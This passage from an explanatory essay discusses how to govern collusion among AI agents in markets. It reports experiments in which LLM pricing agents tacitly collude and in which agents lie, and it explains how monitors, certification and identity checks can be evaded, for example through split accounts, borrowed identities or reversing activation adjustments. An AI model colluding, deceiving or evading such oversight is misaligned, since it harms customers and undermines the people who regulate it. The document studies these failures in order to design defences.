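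The improvement may have been smaller than it looks. The monitor and the grades both relied on specialisation and market share, and firms received notices with the advice to "diversify across commodities". A firm could therefore earn a better grade by following that advice, even if customers gained little. Profits fell by 16% compared with no governance, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute part of that drop to the fines.

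The researchers enforced the rules with a monitoring program that followed a published rulebook and logged every action, but it was not a smart contract. Since the monitor used fixed formulas and public data, a smart contract could probably replace it if the contract controlled the firms' payments. Disposable accounts would be a bigger obstacle. The monitor measured concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' market shares, which gives 1 when one firm sells everything. If that firm split its sales equally between two accounts, the figure would fall to 0.5, and the rules let a firm start recovering its standing at 0.65 or below. A suspended firm could also return under a new name.

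Any such monitor will sometimes flag innocent behaviour. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation. For example, a translator and a code checker that never bid for each other's jobs may have divided the market or may just be good at different things.

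### Why some penalties work better than others

Riemer and colleagues had two small reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1 compete on price for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. Agents told only to maximise profit charged 1.67 on average. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, they charged 1.90 but earned less. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

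Riemer and colleagues then appointed another copy of the model as a warden with the power to fine the sellers. Prices fell only from 1.67 to 1.64. The fines were usually a few percent of profit, much less than the 35% to 100% in the *Institutional AI* experiment.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports more success with a fixed formula. It tested DeepSeek-V3.1 in a market with the same competitive and monopoly prices and compared three remedies: a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored, a hidden profit penalty that grew with the size and duration of a seller's overcharging, and an extra seller that charged random prices near the old competitive level. The table gives results for the prompt that had produced the highest prices, on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

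| Remedy | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

By the end, the hidden penalty took less than 5% of profit on average, about as much as the warden's fines, so its size can't explain why it worked better. The likely reason is that the penalty rose automatically whenever a seller kept overcharging, so high prices reliably earned less, while the warden set each fine at its own discretion. The models also differed, and Garra calls his results exploratory because he ran each condition only seven times.

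Garra found no clear sign in the sellers' notes that they had noticed the penalty. They seem to have learned from their profits alone. The merchants in the CARP experiment, by contrast, kept lying as their sales fell until a note prompted them to reconsider. Prices may be easier to learn from because a seller can see how its profit changes with each price.

These penalties depend on a regulator that knows the competitive price. Garra could calculate it because he had written the formula for demand, but nobody can look up the competitive price of sorting complaints. Adding an extra seller requires no such calculation. A task market could do the same by vouching for an honest newcomer, so that requesters are willing to hire it before it has a record. Somebody would still have to do the newcomer's work, and although the newcomer would undercut high prices, it would not stop evaluators from approving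 junk.

### Evidence that needs no evaluator

For some tasks, a market can avoid evaluators. One way is to rerun the computation, as *EigenAI* does, but each rerun takes about as much computation as the original job.

A cryptographic proof makes rerunning the task unnecessary. The worker runs an agreed program and produces a short proof that the output came from that program and the given input. A smart contract can check the proof with little computing, but producing it takes far more computing than the task itself. If sorting the complaints costs $100, including $20 for computing, a proof that takes a hundred times as much computing would add $2,000. Proofs are best suited to small, exactly specified computations.

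Secure processors, which the Dark DAO uses to control its members, are cheaper. A market could use them to confirm which program produced an output, but this requires trusting the chip and its manufacturer.

These methods suit tasks such as converting a file, running a database query, or getting an answer from a particular model. Like reruns, they can't show whether the program sorted the complaints well.

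A requester can sometimes test judgement without an evaluator by planting questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose it knows the correct cause of 25 of the 500 complaints. Before the work starts, it stores those answers under seal in the contract, which will pay if the worker gets at least 20 right. If mistakes are independent, a worker that sorts 90% of complaints correctly passes 97% of the time, while a cheap program that sorts 60% correctly passes 3% of the time. The gap of 94 percentage points is well above the 55 needed for honest work to pay better than junk in the original example. At 12 cents per complaint, preparing the answers costs about $3.

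Planted questions work for a large batch of similar items, but not for a single legal opinion or piece of original research. A dishonest requester could also seal wrong answers to avoid paying, and the worker would then need someone to judge the dispute. Planted questions don't prevent sham jobs either, because a requester that belongs to the cartel can give its worker the answers.

### Finding out who owns an agent

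None of this evidence shows that one person owns the worker and three of its evaluators. Tomašev and colleagues would admit only agents whose ownership has been verified. Each agent, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent cryptographic identity in a central directory, linked to the legal identity of the person or company that owns it. If an agent broke the rules, the market could revoke its credentials, freeze its stake and mark its past transactions for investigation.

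The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* likewise calls for standard agent IDs and model registries, so people can trace who is responsible for an agent's actions.

Verified ownership would solve several of these problems. An owner with 30 of the 100 evaluators has a 15.8% chance of controlling a random panel of five. If the market allowed each owner only one seat per panel, that chance would be zero. A worker caught selling junk could no longer escape its record by opening another account. In the earlier example, losing its reputation would again cost the worker $1,600, instead of the 79 cents it costs to buy a new record. Requesters could also sue the owner for more than the agent had staked.

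The market could also separate roles, for example by forbidding owners to judge work in a category where they sell. Two evaluators could then no longer approve each other's work in return for approval of their own, whether or not they had discussed it. Idowu and colleagues include structural measures like this alongside sanctions, leniency, monitoring and governance. Structural measures are especially useful against tacit collusion, because nobody has to prove an agreement.

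An owner could still hide behind other people's names. If each borrowed identity cost $50, a cartel of 30 would cost $1,500 to set up. A cartel of that size that can see the panel before it submits work earns about $9 more per job than honest workers, so it would need around 170 jobs to recover the cost. That would be a serious expense in a small market but a minor one in a busy market. People who lend their names can also inform on the owner, so rewards for informers become useful again.

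Agents with different owners can still collude under their real names, and permanent identities make it easier for them to punish a member that cheats on the cartel.

### Certifying agents before they trade

Certification is meant for agents that collude without their owners asking them to. Riemer and colleagues propose requiring agents to pass behavioural tests before they make decisions that affect markets. Competition law mostly punishes agreements and largely tolerates tacit collusion, on the assumption that people find it hard to sustain. Riemer and colleagues think AI agents undermine that assumption. They also found that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it is colluding, so they argue that regulators should test its behaviour in realistic situations.

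One objection is that simple pricing games exaggerate the danger. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets often have a stable set of competitors and predictable demand, which make coordination easier. This reply is weaker for task markets, where newcomers can arrive at any time, although it may apply to a fixed pool of evaluators. Another objection is that people may legally follow a competitor's prices, so agents should be allowed to as well. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law tolerates this among people only because it is hard to prevent or prove.

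Some evidence suggests that developers could produce models that pass such a test. Riemer and colleagues lowered a model's average price from 1.67 to 1.49, close to the competitive price of 1.47, by adjusting its internal activity while it reasoned. The method also worked with three sellers, with different price scales and on another family of models, but it was less effective when only some of the sellers received the adjustment. The reverse adjustment produced the strongest collusion in any of their experiments, so an owner with access to the model's internals might be able to undo the original adjustment after certification.

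Certifying the model alone would not be enough. Garra ran the same DeepSeek model with two prompts that both told it to maximise long-run profit. The price index was −0.17 when the prompt mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales, and 0.57 when it warned against undermining profitability. A useful certificate would therefore have to cover the prompt and other settings, and the market would need a way to confirm that the agent still used them, perhaps by using secure processors. The agent's competitors also matter, and the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends testing how agents behave when they interact with other systems.

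Riemer and colleagues acknowledge in their slides on the proposal that an adequate certification will be difficult to design. A certification for a task market would also have to test whether evaluators approve one another's poor work, which pricing games don't measure.

### Privacy, open entry and central control

Verified ownership could expose a company's private business, because anyone who knew which addresses belonged to it could see on a public ledger what its agents bought, what they paid and whom they hired. To limit this, the directory could keep names confidential and give each owner a credential that proves only that the owner is registered. Liu and colleagues' ring signatures contain a tag that shows when the same agent has reported twice without revealing which agent it is. A similar tag could stop one owner from registering two evaluators under different addresses, but somebody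 would still have to check that each owner received only one credential.

Identity checks and certificates also make entry harder, and could exclude capable developers who lack the right documents or can't afford the tests. This may help a cartel of workers, because newcomers are the main threat to its high prices. A market could reduce the problem by checking only evaluators and leaving the work open to anyone. Places on evaluation panels are already limited, and hidden ownership does the most damage there. Workers could still whitewash their records, so the market would have to rely on their stakes and on better-protected reputation scores.

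The remaining objection is that whoever runs the directory and issues the certificates could shut out a competitor or register fifty accounts for a friend, so a cartel would have to corrupt only one organisation. Several competing issuers would spread the power, but a cartel would go to the least careful one. Tomašev and colleagues list the capture of infrastructure among the problems regulation has to address, and they want a balance between centralised and decentralised oversight.

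A market could limit each body's power by giving it a narrow job. An issuer that controls entry doesn't need the power to reverse payments or change verdicts, and a monitor that imposes fines can be required to follow published rules, as in the *Institutional AI* experiment. Such a market would have less central control than a freelancing site, but its users would again have to trust particular organisations.
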